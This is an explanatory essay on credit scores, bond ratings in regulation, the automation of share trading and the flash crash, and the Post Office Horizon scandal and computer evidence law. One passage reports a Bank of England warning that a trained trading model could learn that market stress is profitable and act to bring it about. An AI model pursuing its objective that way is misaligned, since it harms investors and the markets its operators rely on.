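In 2018 Congress told the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), which regulates Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, to set up a process for approving newer credit scores. According to FHFA's timeline, *Credit Scores* (2026), the agency took until October 2022 to approve two models, FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0. It planned to require both on every loan, but in January 2025 it postponed the change indefinitely after complaints from the industry.

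On 8 July 2025 the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) announced that lenders would be able to choose between the old FICO score and VantageScore 4.0 for loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The two companies accepted the first loans with the new score from a limited group of lenders in April 2026, and opened the choice to all approved lenders on 9 September. On 30 September they adjusted their upfront fees to account for differences between the two scores. At the start of October 2026 lenders still could not use FICO 10T for these loans, four years after its approval, and FHFA had set no date for retiring the old score.

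Fannie Mae took about three months to follow Freddie Mac in adopting the credit score in 1995. Replacing it was harder because investors now depended on it. Investors needed to know how a different score would have rated earlier borrowers before they could use it to judge loans, so the two companies published historical scores for tens of millions of past loans. The new arrangement also gives lenders a reason to pick whichever score rates the borrower more favourably, and FHFA has promised safeguards "as appropriate".

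Fannie Mae dropped its minimum credit score of 620 for loans assessed by Desktop Underwriter from 16 November 2025, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Ending Its Hard 620 Score Cutoff* (2025). Freddie Mac had already made a similar change. A score below 620 no longer disqualifies these applicants by itself, though it can still affect the fees on their loans.

### Prejudice and the price of credit

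A scorecard gives the same points for the same answers, whereas a loan officer who dislikes an applicant can usually find a reason to refuse. Scoring also cut lenders' costs and helped them reach customers over a wider area, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007).

Ann Schnare, a senior vice president at Freddie Mac, told American Banker that Loan Prospector predicted repayment equally well for African-American, Hispanic and white borrowers, and that cutting costs by $400 would allow 8 per cent more African-Americans to qualify for a mortgage. Freddie Mac was promoting the software, and the $400 saving was hypothetical.

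A credit score can be equally accurate for different racial groups and still leave them with unequal access to credit. Suppose that 5 per cent of borrowers with a score of 700 default, whatever their race, and that default rates are also equal across races at every other score. If 70 per cent of white applicants and 45 per cent of Black applicants score above 660, a lender that uses 660 as its cutoff will still accept a much larger share of white applicants.

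Rice and Swesnik (2014) trace such gaps to the history of American housing. In the 1930s a federal agency marked communities of colour as high risk on its maps, and official programmes kept excluding them from cheaper loans for decades. Many residents had to use more expensive lenders. Rice and Swesnik argue that scoring systems often penalise people for the type of credit they use, so borrowers can lose points even when they had no better option.

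Schnare answered part of this with data from the Federal Housing Administration, a government mortgage insurer, which showed that African-Americans used finance companies no more often than white people did. But an insurer's data may miss people who never got a mortgage. The old FICO score used for mortgages also did not count on-time rent payments, which FHFA says the newer models can take into account.

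The Federal Reserve notes that loan officers also look at past credit records, so going back to loan officers would not remove the inherited disadvantage. These figures don't measure how much prejudice scoring removed, because that would require comparing loan officers' decisions with score-based decisions on the same applicants.

### Bond ratings as a legal test

A bond rating is a letter grade for how likely a company, town or other borrower is to repay its debt. John Moody and his competitors began publishing these grades in manuals for investors in the early twentieth century, according to Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business*. An investor who disagreed with a grade could ignore it.

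In the 1930s, US regulators restricted banks' purchases of bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the securities markets, wrote ratings into its capital rule for brokers, allowing them to hold less capital for bonds with good grades from "nationally recognized" rating organisations.

Suppose a broker owns $10 million of bonds and must hold capital equal to 5 per cent of their value if they are highly rated and 15 per cent if they are not. A high rating reduces the capital he must hold by $1 million, even if he thinks the agency is wrong. A high rating from an unrecognised agency would not reduce it, however good the agency's analysis.

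Regulators later used ratings to limit what money market funds could buy and to set capital requirements for banks. By the mid-2000s, a home buyer's FICO score could affect the rating of a bundle of mortgages, and that rating could affect how much capital the bundle's owner needed. A bank that bought a highly rated mortgage security met the regulators' standard even if the rating was lenient. The Reason Foundation argues that lenient ratings drew too much money into mortgages and inflated house prices.

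### After the references came out

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010 in response to the financial crisis. Most of the Act added new rules, but Section 939A ordered every federal agency to find and remove the references to credit ratings in its regulations and substitute a standard of creditworthiness that it considered appropriate. Mollengarden draws attention to this section in *Credit Ratings, Congress, and Mandatory Self-Reliance*.

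Congress removed some references to ratings itself, replacing "not of investment grade" in one banking statute with a reference to standards that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation would set (University of Cincinnati College of Law, *Section 939*). The agencies took longer. The Federal Reserve had 46 references to remove, most of them in its capital requirements for banks, according to GlobalCapital's *Fed Needs To Remove 46 Credit-Rating Rule References*. The SEC removed ratings from its capital rules for brokers in 2014 but was still working through other rules in June 2023, when one of its commissioners welcomed a change that replaced ratings with a standard based on credit risk models (Lizarraga, 2023).

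De Pascalis (2016), in *Reducing regulatory reliance on credit ratings to address investors' over-reliance*, argues that the agencies' reforms took the form they did partly because it was hard to find a valid alternative that everyone would accept. Bradshaw concluded that regulators still relied substantially on ratings in early 2020.

Private investors came to rely more on credit ratings. For *The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets*, Baghai, Becker and Pitschner (2024) searched the published investment rules of bond funds for references to ratings. They excluded money market funds, which were subject to rating-based regulation until the end of 2016. The share using ratings rose from 90.0 per cent in 2010 to 94.4 per cent in 2020 among US funds, and from 46.8 per cent in 2012 to 65.8 per cent in 2021 among European funds.

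These figures count any mention of ratings, including the phrase "investment grade" on its own. Only 60 per cent of the US documents referred directly to an agency, a letter grade or ratings in general. But the wording matched what funds held. Funds that described themselves as investment grade held 96 per cent of their corporate bonds in that category, compared with 60 per cent for funds that did not mention ratings.

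The study shows that deleting a measure from public rules need not reduce its use in private contracts. It does not show that section 939A failed to reduce reliance on ratings, because their use was already growing before 2008 and might have grown faster without the law. Baghai and colleagues suggest that investors may still trust ratings of ordinary bonds, since the worst losses came from more complicated securities. Funds also compete for clients, who want risk limits they can understand and enforce. Schwab paid $119 million to settle investors' claims that its YieldPlus Fund had departed from its stated investment policies. A third possibility is that everyone uses ratings because everyone else does, so a manager with a better measure would have to explain it to each client.

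## How trading passed from exchange floors to software

A lender who distrusts a credit score can take a day to read the borrower's file, but share trading became too fast for anyone to consider each trade. An average trade on the New York Stock Exchange took about two minutes in 1984, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Transformation & Regulation*. The SEC's *Concept Release on Equity Market Structure* (2010) put the average for small orders there at 0.7 seconds in October 2009, and computers at some exchanges responded in less than a thousandth of a second. People who wanted to control trading therefore had to set limits beforehand or cancel trades afterwards.

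### What a market maker did

A market maker is a trader who continuously quotes prices at which he will buy and sell. Suppose he offers to buy a share at $20.00 and sell one at $20.10. If one customer sells to him and another buys from him a minute later, he keeps the ten-cent difference, called the spread. The customers do not have to wait for each other, but he risks a loss if the price falls while he holds the share.

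The New York exchange assigned each stock to a single market maker, the specialist, who stood at a post on the trading floor. In *Blended Automation*, Beunza and Millo (2015) describe the work of specialists they watched in 2003. Brokers walked up to the post with their clients' orders. The specialist could hold an auction of up to 30 seconds and set one price for everybody. He also traded with his own firm's money to keep the price from jumping. One specialist recalled losing money on twelve orders in a row and making some on the last, after which a floor official told him it had been a good trade.

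Much of the specialist's job was discretion. When a broker mentioned a large buy order, the specialist told him that the stock looked "a little heavy", meaning that many others were buying and the broker might do better to come back later. Investors with large orders relied on such hints because announcing the whole order would have moved the price against them.

The specialist's view of other people's orders also gave him opportunities to cheat. In 2003 regulators accused specialists of trading ahead of their customers, and the specialists' firms agreed to pay $240 million to settle. Specialists were also accused of habitually freezing the system that matched small orders automatically. They replied that they could not hold an auction while a computer kept changing the price.

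### Price first, then time

An electronic order book lists the prices and quantities at which people are willing to trade a security. A program called a matching engine pairs buyers with sellers by fixed rules, usually giving priority to the best price and then to the earliest order.

| Seller | Order arrived | Lowest price accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10:00:01 | $20.05 |
| Ben | 10:00:04 | $20.03 |
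| Carla | 10:00:06 | $20.03 |

A buyer now sends an order for 250 shares at up to $20.05. Ben and Carla are asking a lower price than Ann, so their shares sell first, although she has waited longest. The engine sells Ben's shares and then Carla's at $20.03, sells 50 of Ann's at $20.05, and keeps her other 50 on the list. If the buyer had wanted only 100 shares, Ben would have sold all his shares and Carla none, because her order came two seconds after his. A gap of two millionths of a second would have had the same effect, so traders began paying for speed.

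The engine cannot favour a friend or advise the buyer to come back later. Whoever chose the priority rule decided how every trade would be matched. Other rules would benefit different traders. An exchange could, for example, divide the buyer's order between Ben and Carla, or collect orders for a while and match them all at one price, as the specialist did.

### How the screens took over

Early electronic systems mostly carried messages or displayed prices. Instinet, founded in 1969, let large investors trade with one another by computer. Nasdaq opened in 1971 as a network of screens showing quotes from dealers across the United States, but brokers still had to telephone a dealer to trade. That year, the economist Fischer Black proposed automating the New York exchange.

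The London Stock Exchange launched its own quotation system, SEAQ, in October 1986. Market makers typed their prices into it, but people still agreed each deal by telephone. The exchange expected its members to keep using the trading floor, but nearly all share trading left it within months because traders could now see every quote from their desks. An electronic order book replaced telephone dealing in London's largest shares only in 1997, long after the floor had gone.

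In *Markets in Milliseconds*, the opening chapter of his book on the automation of finance, the sociologist Pardo-Guerra (2019) looks for the political project behind these changes. He finds many separate projects, often the work of engineers well below the top of their organisations, and writes that financial automation "just sort of happened". Each new system relied on cables, standards and routines that people had built for other purposes, so no single device or moment brought automation about.

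Some engineers foresaw the result. In 1987 Peter Bennett, one of the main developers of London's systems, showed the exchange's managers a poster in which satellites linked Tokyo, London and New York, and supercomputers had replaced the trading floors. But the poster was a vision rather than a plan that somebody had the power to carry out, and London's order book was still ten years away.

Island, an American electronic trading network that opened in 1996, began even more accidentally. In a 2014 history of Island, Pardo-Guerra and the sociologist Donald MacKenzie describe how the programmer Josh Levine wrote software that helped day traders send orders to Nasdaq's system for small trades. His users often wanted to trade with one another, so he added a way to match their orders, and this grew into Island. SEC rules adopted in 1996 then helped bring such networks' prices into the public quotes.

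### A rule against waiting

The New York exchange kept its floor far longer than London did, and handled about four-fifths of the trading in the stocks it listed until the mid-2000s. One reason was a rule that other venues could not simply trade at a worse price than the one quoted on the floor, even though getting the floor's price meant waiting for a person to respond.

In 2005 the SEC adopted Regulation NMS (National Market System). Its Rule 611 requires every trading venue to have procedures that prevent trades at prices worse than a "protected" quote displayed elsewhere. A quote is protected only if it is automated, so that a computer can trade against it immediately. Suppose the floor offers a share at $20.00 and an electronic exchange offers it at $20.01. If the floor's quote is manual, a buyer's computer may bypass it and buy at $20.01.

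The regulation allowed traders to bypass people who took too long, but it did not close any floor or transfer anyone's powers to a program. Beunza and Millo conclude that the law forced the New York exchange to automate, and that the arrival of cheap, fast matching engines does not explain the decision. The SEC called technology a primary driver of change across the market and the new rule an important impetus for the New York exchange. These accounts are compatible, since matching engines had been available for years before the exchange fully opened its quotes to them in October 2006.

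Pardo-Guerra's description of automation without a master plan fits the decades spent building trading systems better than it fits New York's last step towards automation. Because that step had a public legal cause, it is a stronger candidate for a turning point than anything in London.

The SEC's figures for shares listed on the New York exchange show how quickly trading changed.

| | 2005 | 2009 |
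|---|---|---|
| Share of volume handled by the exchange | 79.1% (January) | 25.1% (October) |
| Average time to execute a small order there | 10.1 seconds (January) | 0.7 seconds (October) |
| Average daily trades, all venues | 2.9 million | 22.1 million (January–October) |
| Average size of a trade, all venues | 724 shares | 268 shares (January–October) |

Trades became smaller partly because brokers offered programs that divided a large order into many small ones and sent them to different venues over time. The trader who had once negotiated the sale now chose a program and its settings.

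Shares also traded in many more places. In September 2009 no exchange handled more than 19.4 per cent of American share volume. About 32 "dark pools", which do not display their orders publicly, handled 7.9 per cent, and more than 200 brokers and dealers filled another 17.5 per cent internally. The SEC's figures for the New York exchange show that a specialist watching one post could no longer see most of the trading in his stock, though the SEC warned that the figures did not show whether long-term investors were better off.

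### The floor's attempt to stay

John Thain, the New York exchange's chief executive, decided to run a matching engine and keep the trading floor, although London and Paris had replaced theirs. Under his Hybrid Market, which the exchange introduced in 2006 and 2007, specialists held auctions while the engine matched orders continuously. The specialists could not keep up. "The order walks away from you," one told Beunza and Millo. By the time a specialist had found a buyer for an order, the engine had already filled it.

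The share of trading handled by specialists and brokers, the two groups who worked on the floor, fell to nearly half its earlier level between 2006 and 2007, and three of the five trading rooms closed. The exchange lost business partly because of the people on the floor, but also because its computers took 360 milliseconds to process an order, while its rivals needed about ten.

A new chief executive, Duncan Niederauer, brought floor traders into the redesign. In the version launched in November 2008, people ran the auctions that opened and closed the day, and they took over when a price moved past a set threshold. For the rest of the day, the specialists, now called designated market makers, traded through algorithms. They gave up their early view of incoming orders, and the exchange paid them subsidies.

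The new market makers' share of trading rose to 13 per cent in 2009, more than three times the specialists' level in 2007. The exchange stopped losing business to its rivals but did not win back what it had lost. When Beunza and Millo observed a market maker for an hour that year, he was watching six screens and no brokers came to his post. He still had to quote prices in his stocks, but software now did most of the quoting. The daily auctions gave the floor traders the income and practice they needed in case the software failed.

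### Selling by rule in 1987

Selling by rule had already caused trouble in markets when people still carried out the trades. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by 22.6 per cent. Much of the blame fell on program trading, the use of computers to trade whole baskets of shares. Some pension funds used a strategy called portfolio insurance, which required them to sell stock index futures as prices fell. A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date, and an index future lets an investor bet on or insure against a move in the whole market. One fund could limit its losses this way, but when many followed the same rule, each sale pushed prices down and triggered the next.

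How much this mattered is still open to argument, because share prices also fell steeply in countries where hardly anyone used the strategy. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, completed an interim report on futures trading by 9 November 1987 and a longer one early the next year (CFTC, 1988). The exchanges then adopted circuit breakers, rules that halt all share trading after a very large fall in the index.

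### The afternoon of 6 May 2010

The circuit breakers did not stop the crash of 6 May 2010, because the Dow's fall of about 9 per cent was too small to trigger them. The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC. The table combines its timeline with two entries from CME Group, which ran the futures exchange, about the consulting firm Accenture. All times are New York time.

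| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | A fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 index futures, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:41–2:44 | Fast trading firms that had bought some of these futures start selling too, and the price falls by about 3 per cent |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | The fast firms trade over 27,000 contracts but increase their holdings by only about 200, and the price drops further |
| 2:45:28 | The futures exchange's computer pauses trading for five seconds |
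| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the futures price soon begins to recover |
| 2:46:10 | The New York Stock Exchange slows trading in Accenture |
| 2:47:54 | Accenture shares sell for one cent on another venue |
| About 2:51 | The selling program finishes |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The fund company had instructed its program to sell at a rate equal to 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how little time it took. This rule assumes that a busy market has plenty of buyers. If 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, the program sells 900 in the next. If fast traders then pass those contracts back and forth until volume reaches 30,000 a minute, the program sells 2,700 in the following minute, even though no new buyers want to hold the contracts.

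A person made the crucial decision by choosing this setting. The same fund company had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using both human traders and programs that took account of price and time. On 6 May the sale took about twenty minutes. Someone at the company could have stopped the program, but only by recognising the problem in the few minutes when prices were collapsing.

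The five-second pause was also automatic. The futures exchange had written the rule in advance, and its computer applied it when further trades would have moved the price too far. Nobody could have found out what was happening in five seconds, but the pause gave some selling time to subside and buyers, many of them also using programs, time to return.

Shares kept falling after futures had started to recover. Many trading firms had set their programs to stop when prices moved unusually far, so that people could check the data and the firm's losses. Each firm had a good reason to pause, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers. Some order books were left with only placeholder quotes at prices such as one cent or $100,000, which market makers had posted without expecting anyone to trade at them.

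### What the people on the floor achieved

The New York exchange switched to manual trading, or tried to, more than 70,000 times that day, against about 50 on a normal day. Beunza and Millo report that it did not have to cancel any trades made on its floor, while rival exchanges and its own electronic subsidiary had to cancel some of theirs. Procter & Gamble shares, for example, traded as low as $39 elsewhere but never below $56 on the floor. Brokers on the floor ran to the market maker's post and agreed that no news could explain the fall.

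Beunza and Millo credit the floor traders' judgment and their duty to keep quoting. Their comparison of cancelled trades came partly from the exchange's own lawyer, though the official figures agree with it. However, CME Group pointed out that when the New York exchange slowed trading in Procter & Gamble, 3M and Accenture, computers sent orders that did not wait to venues that may have had fewer buyers. The exchange's manual quotes also lost their protection under Rule 611, so other venues could ignore them even when they offered better prices.

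The floor still had business in that half hour, when the exchange's market share rose to 26 per cent from 21 per cent on earlier days. The people on the floor probably protected the customers whose orders stayed there, but they could not protect the market as a whole. Slowing trading in one place may also have made prices worse elsewhere.

### Five months to explain half an hour

People had time to use their judgment only after the crash. Nasdaq announced that it would cancel trades more than 60 per cent away from the market price, so a seller who had received 59 per cent less had to accept his loss. Other venues cancelled trades too, and PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report* put the total at nearly 21,000. This was an override on a very large scale, but officials chose the threshold after the trades had taken place.

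According to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, the agencies published preliminary findings on 18 May and their full findings on 30 September, 147 days after the crash. Investigators had to combine records from many venues whose clocks and formats differed.

People disagreed about the cause of the crash on 6 May 2010. In a survey that June, over 80 per cent of financial advisers to American retail investors blamed an overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading, in which firms use very fast programs to make large numbers of short-term trades. *The Flash Crash*, a study using detailed records of futures trading, found that these firms had not caused the crash. They traded that day much as they had on the previous three, holding few contracts for long and accepting more offers from others than they supplied. The study attributed the fall to a brief but very large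 gap between how much long-term traders wanted to sell and how much they wanted to buy, which other traders filled only at a much lower price.

According to that finding, the fast firms did not start the crash, but their huge trading volume did little to help when somebody needed to hold on to the contracts. In 2015 US prosecutors added another possible cause. They charged Navinder Sarao, whom the official findings of 2010 had not mentioned, with pushing futures prices down by placing orders he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, pleaded guilty the following year.

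### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a mistake in installing software. The SEC later found that a technician had copied new code to only seven of the firm's eight servers. The eighth still contained an old, unused function, which a setting in the new software accidentally switched on. The function could no longer detect when an order had been filled, so it kept sending orders.

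While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight's system made about four million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes. Knight's systems had sent automatic emails about an error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly, which activated the old function there too.

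The SEC already required brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls that could have limited the damage. It had proposed these controls in January 2010 and adopted them that November. Knight had a limit on the relevant account but had not connected it to the system that sent the orders. Its staff were present throughout and had full authority to switch the system off. The firm paid a $12 million penalty and merged with a competitor the next year.

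### Brakes that work without people

Regulators and exchanges took back some control after 2010, mostly by adding rules for computers to follow. The first, a pilot programme described by PLANSPONSOR, halted trading for five minutes in any S&P 500 stock that rose or fell by 10 per cent or more within five minutes.

From 2013, price bands replaced these halts. A computer calculates a stock's average price over the previous five minutes and blocks trades too far above or below it. If the average is $40 and the permitted distance is 5 per cent, nobody can trade below $38 or above $42. If the market stays at one of these limits for 15 seconds, trading in the stock stops for five minutes.

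Pre-trade risk checks take place before an order reaches an exchange. The broker's system must block any order that is implausibly large or would take the customer past a credit limit. A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders and prevents it from sending new ones. A person can trigger it, or the firm can set it to trigger automatically when losses pass a certain amount.

People set the percentages and limits, so they have regained some control over what kinds of trade can happen, but they rarely decide whether a particular trade goes ahead. The five-minute pause is a partial exception because it gives traders time to look for news before an auction restarts trading. On the New York exchange, a designated market maker can run that auction.

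Beunza and Millo warned that circuit breakers for single stocks might remove the New York exchange's ability to switch to manual trading. They also doubted that short daily auctions would be enough to train new floor traders. Automatic trading pauses can also interfere with one another. On 24 August 2015, price bands caused nearly 1,300 pauses. Many affected exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares, and traders struggled to value a fund while some of the shares it held were not trading.

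The New York Stock Exchange closed its floor for two months from 23 March 2020 because of the coronavirus, and trading continued without it. A study of the closure by Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch found that spreads, volatility and pricing errors increased, most of all around the opening and closing auctions. The exchange could operate without its floor traders, but they had still been improving its prices around the auctions, where it had kept a role for them.

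### Cheaper trades, and who gained

Automation made trading cheaper for most investors. Beunza and Millo cite a 2011 study by Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld, which found that automation narrowed the spread between buying and selling prices. If the spread on a share falls from ten cents to two, someone who buys 100 shares and later sells them at unchanged quotes loses $2 instead of $10. A rule that ranks orders by price and time also prevents the favouritism that regulators had alleged on the New York floor.

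Fast trading firms also gained. Exchanges earned money by renting them space for their servers beside the matching engine and selling them data directly, which gave the firms prices a few thousandths of a second before people who used the public feed. Brokers for small investors benefited too. The SEC found that eight large brokers sent nearly all of their customers' ordinary orders to dealers outside the exchanges. It also found that most of these brokers either received payment for the orders, generally 0.1 cent a share or less, or were affiliated with such a dealer.

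The fast firms earn part of their income from other investors. When a price changes, the first program to react can trade against quotes that their owners have not yet had time to withdraw. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill studied these races in a 2022 paper using London Stock Exchange records. The races made up about 20 per cent of trading volume, and six firms accounted for more than 80 per cent of the wins and losses. They estimated that removing the races would reduce the cost of trading by 17 per cent, so automated markets can cost more than necessary even if they are cheaper than the old floors.

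Specialists lost the most, along with the clerks and brokers who had worked around them. The specialists' privileges had come with duties to the market, but the high-speed trading firms that took over much of their work had no such duties. These firms could stop trading when prices became dangerous, as many did in 2010.

### Regulation NMS and learning programs

In September 2025 the SEC held a public discussion on whether to keep Rule 611, which had pushed the New York exchange to automate. A year earlier it had voted to cut the maximum fee for trading against a displayed quote from 0.3 to 0.1 cents a share, and to let some stocks trade in steps of half a cent. It later postponed compliance with both changes to November 2026. Repealing Rule 611 would let traders ignore a better automated price elsewhere, but it would not by itself give people more time to decide. Brokers would still owe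 their customers the best terms reasonably available.

Trading firms have been moving from programs that follow written instructions to models that learn from data. The International Monetary Fund reported in October 2024 that 19 per cent of patent applications for algorithmic trading had AI content in 2017, and more than half had it in every year since 2020. Firms apply for patents on what they want to protect, so the applications are a poor guide to how much trading such models control.

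In April 2025 the Bank of England warned that firms using similar models might all sell at once, much as the portfolio insurers had in 1987. It also warned that a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act in ways that make it more likely. Price bands and kill switches would apply to such models as they do to any other source of orders, but investigators might find the models harder to explain. In 2010 investigators traced much of the selling to a single instruction about volume, and a trained model may not contain such an instruction.

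## When a system's output counts as proof

After the crash of May 2010, American regulators could collect trading records from every exchange. People accused of owing or stealing money on the basis of a computer record can rarely get comparable evidence. Even if they have the right to contest the record, the evidence that would clear them is often in a system their accuser controls.

Suppose an institution treats a system's output as correct until somebody disproves it, and the system wrongly charges 1,000 people. If one in ten can get the records they need, and half of those convince the institution, 50 people are cleared and 950 pay. The institution sees only 50 successful complaints and may conclude that its system is nearly always right.

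The British Post Office, Australia's welfare agency and the Dutch tax administration all put people in this position, but software played a different part in each case.

### A shortfall on the screen

Self-employed subpostmasters run most British post offices, and their contracts made them responsible for losses. In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu. Horizon recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the branch had less, the screen showed a shortfall.

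In two judgments in 2019, Mr Justice Fraser, the High Court judge who heard the subpostmasters' claims against the Post Office, examined how they dealt with shortfalls shown by Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure. At the end of each accounting period, a subpostmaster had to accept the total before the branch could continue trading normally. Some who could neither find the error nor cover the shortfall falsely declared that their cash matched Horizon's figure, which allowed the Post Office to prosecute them for false accounting.

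In 2015, a subpostmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record £8,000 in cash that she was moving to a smaller branch. The screen did not respond, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The accounts then showed £32,000 arriving, which created a £24,000 shortfall even though no cash was missing.

The Post Office could bring its own prosecutions without the police or the Crown Prosecution Service. In the seven years before Horizon, courts convicted an average of six subpostmasters or staff a year, according to Computer Weekly's *Court rule that fuelled Post Office's prosecution rampage*. The public inquiry put the number convicted between 1999 and 2015 at around 1,000, or nearly 60 a year, as reported in The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. Some counts are closer to 700 because they include only cases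 the Post Office prosecuted itself.

A rise on that scale could have been a warning, but it could also have looked like success, since a better accounting system should catch more thieves. Even a very reliable system can be wrong in most of the cases that reach court, because prosecutors only look at the accounts that fail to balance. Suppose 10,000 branches balance their accounts every week, and the software wrongly shows a large shortfall once in every 10,000 accounts. If real theft causes 25 shortfalls a year and software errors cause 52, about two-thirds of the shortfalls are false.

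### The rule about computer evidence

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required a prosecutor in England and Wales who relied on a computer record to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes this rule and its repeal. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repealing it, and Parliament passed the repeal in 1999. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not.

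The Post Office had supported the change, calling the old rule "somewhat onerous" for prosecutors in its response to the Law Commission's consultation, Computer Weekly reports. The Law Commission thought most computer errors were either obvious or caused by bad data, but a false shortfall in Horizon looked the same as a real one.

In theory, defendants only had to show that the software might have been faulty, and the prosecution then had to prove that it was not. In Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal?*, the retired barrister Stephen Mason argues that subpostmasters usually could not raise that doubt, because they could not see the bugs and had no evidence of them. He cites the trial of Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey. Her lawyers repeatedly asked for more information about Horizon, but in 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000, and she went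 to prison while pregnant. By contrast, the public inquiry had reviewed over 270,000 documents by July 2025, according to Hodge Jones & Allen's *Volume 1 of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's Report*.

It is less clear how much the presumption itself contributed to the convictions. Boing Boing's *Courts in UK may stop treating computer data as legally infallible* (2024) notes that the Post Office apparently did not invoke it in the Horizon cases, though it may have affected them anyway. Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty, so no court tested the evidence against them. Some pleaded guilty to false accounting so that the Post Office would drop a theft charge. The old rule was also weaker than it sounds. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills had been working, so a Post Office employee's evidence might have satisfied the rule too.

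Capture, the Post Office's earlier accounting software, is another reason for doubt. Branches used it in the 1990s, when section 69 still applied, and the Post Office prosecuted people over shortfalls then too. *Post Office Capture appeal objections not 'right, just or fair'* (Flinders, 2026) reports that the Post Office was opposing an appeal in a Capture case in June 2026. If the appeal succeeds, it will suggest that the old rule could also fail to stop a wrongful conviction. Subpostmasters probably needed access to Fujitsu's records of known faults more than they needed a different presumption.

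### What the Post Office knew

In his judgment of December 2019, Fraser concluded that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times. He found the original version "not remotely robust" and compared the Post Office's insistence that Horizon was reliable to "maintaining that the earth is flat". Fujitsu staff could also change a branch's accounts without the subpostmaster knowing, which the Post Office had denied for years.

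In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned it that Fujitsu's main expert witness had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office largely stopped prosecuting subpostmasters over the next two years, but it did not give Clarke's advice to the people it had already convicted. It then spent more than £100 million trying to stop subpostmasters proving that Horizon was at fault, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

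The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, holding that the Post Office's failures to investigate and disclose faults made these prosecutions an affront to the conscience of the court. Sir Wyn Williams, who chaired the public inquiry, later found that senior and more junior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors. Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had "disastrous impact on victims"* quotes this finding from the first volume of his report, published in July 2025.

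Software faults created false shortfalls, which were hard to contest because the system had no dispute button. But Post Office managers and lawyers chose to treat shortfalls as theft and to withhold evidence of the faults from the defence. It is hard to blame the software for the convictions that remained in place after Clarke's warning.

### Clearing the convictions

By early 2024, after a television drama brought the case to a much wider public, the government no longer wanted to wait for hundreds of separate appeals. The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act quashed the convictions it covered as soon as it became law on 24 May 2024 (Mayer Brown, 2025). Ministers accepted that it would probably clear some people who had stolen. The Horizon records were too unreliable to separate the guilty from the innocent, and a full hearing for everyone would have taken years.

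The first volume of the inquiry's report covers the harm to subpostmasters and their compensation. Williams found a real possibility that 13 people had taken their own lives because of what happened to them. In its response, *We apologise unreservedly*, Post Office said that 9,100 people had received over £1.2 billion in compensation.

The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry also covers how the Post Office conducted its prosecutions and what executives there and at Fujitsu knew, according to its *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025). Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* said the final report would appear in September 2026 at the earliest, and that even this was very unlikely. The police are waiting for the report before recommending criminal charges.

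### The presumption in 2026

In January 2025 the government asked for views on whether the presumption about computers was still appropriate. It proposed that any reform should apply only to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts, and not to material that a device merely records, such as a text message or photograph. The government put breathalyser readouts in the second group, although a breathalyser calculates its result from a sensor's measurement.

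National Technology News' *UK government to examine the presumption that computer evidence is always correct* reports the government's concern that requiring prosecutors to prove every device worked correctly could slow down cases.

In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed in the House of Lords that section 69 be brought back. She argued that the presumption in effect reversed the burden of proof in some criminal cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). In March she proposed a different amendment, under which a court would admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

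The second of these conditions might have revived the old problem, because a defendant without records may be unable to mount a reasonable challenge. The amendment was meant to address this by requiring court rules to provide a fair opportunity to question the evidence. In the same debate, Baroness Kidron asked the minister how someone could contest a computer error without proper access to the system (speech on Parallel Parliament).

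Chakrabarti withdrew both amendments. Lord Arbuthnot, a longtime campaigner for the subpostmasters, had met the minister, Baroness Levitt, and thought she intended to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases. According to Parallel Parliament, he also described a letter in which she wrote that in France a party must show that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and in Germany a system must pass formal tests before a court can rely on its output. Arbuthnot pointed out that criminal justice in these countries had not stopped working.

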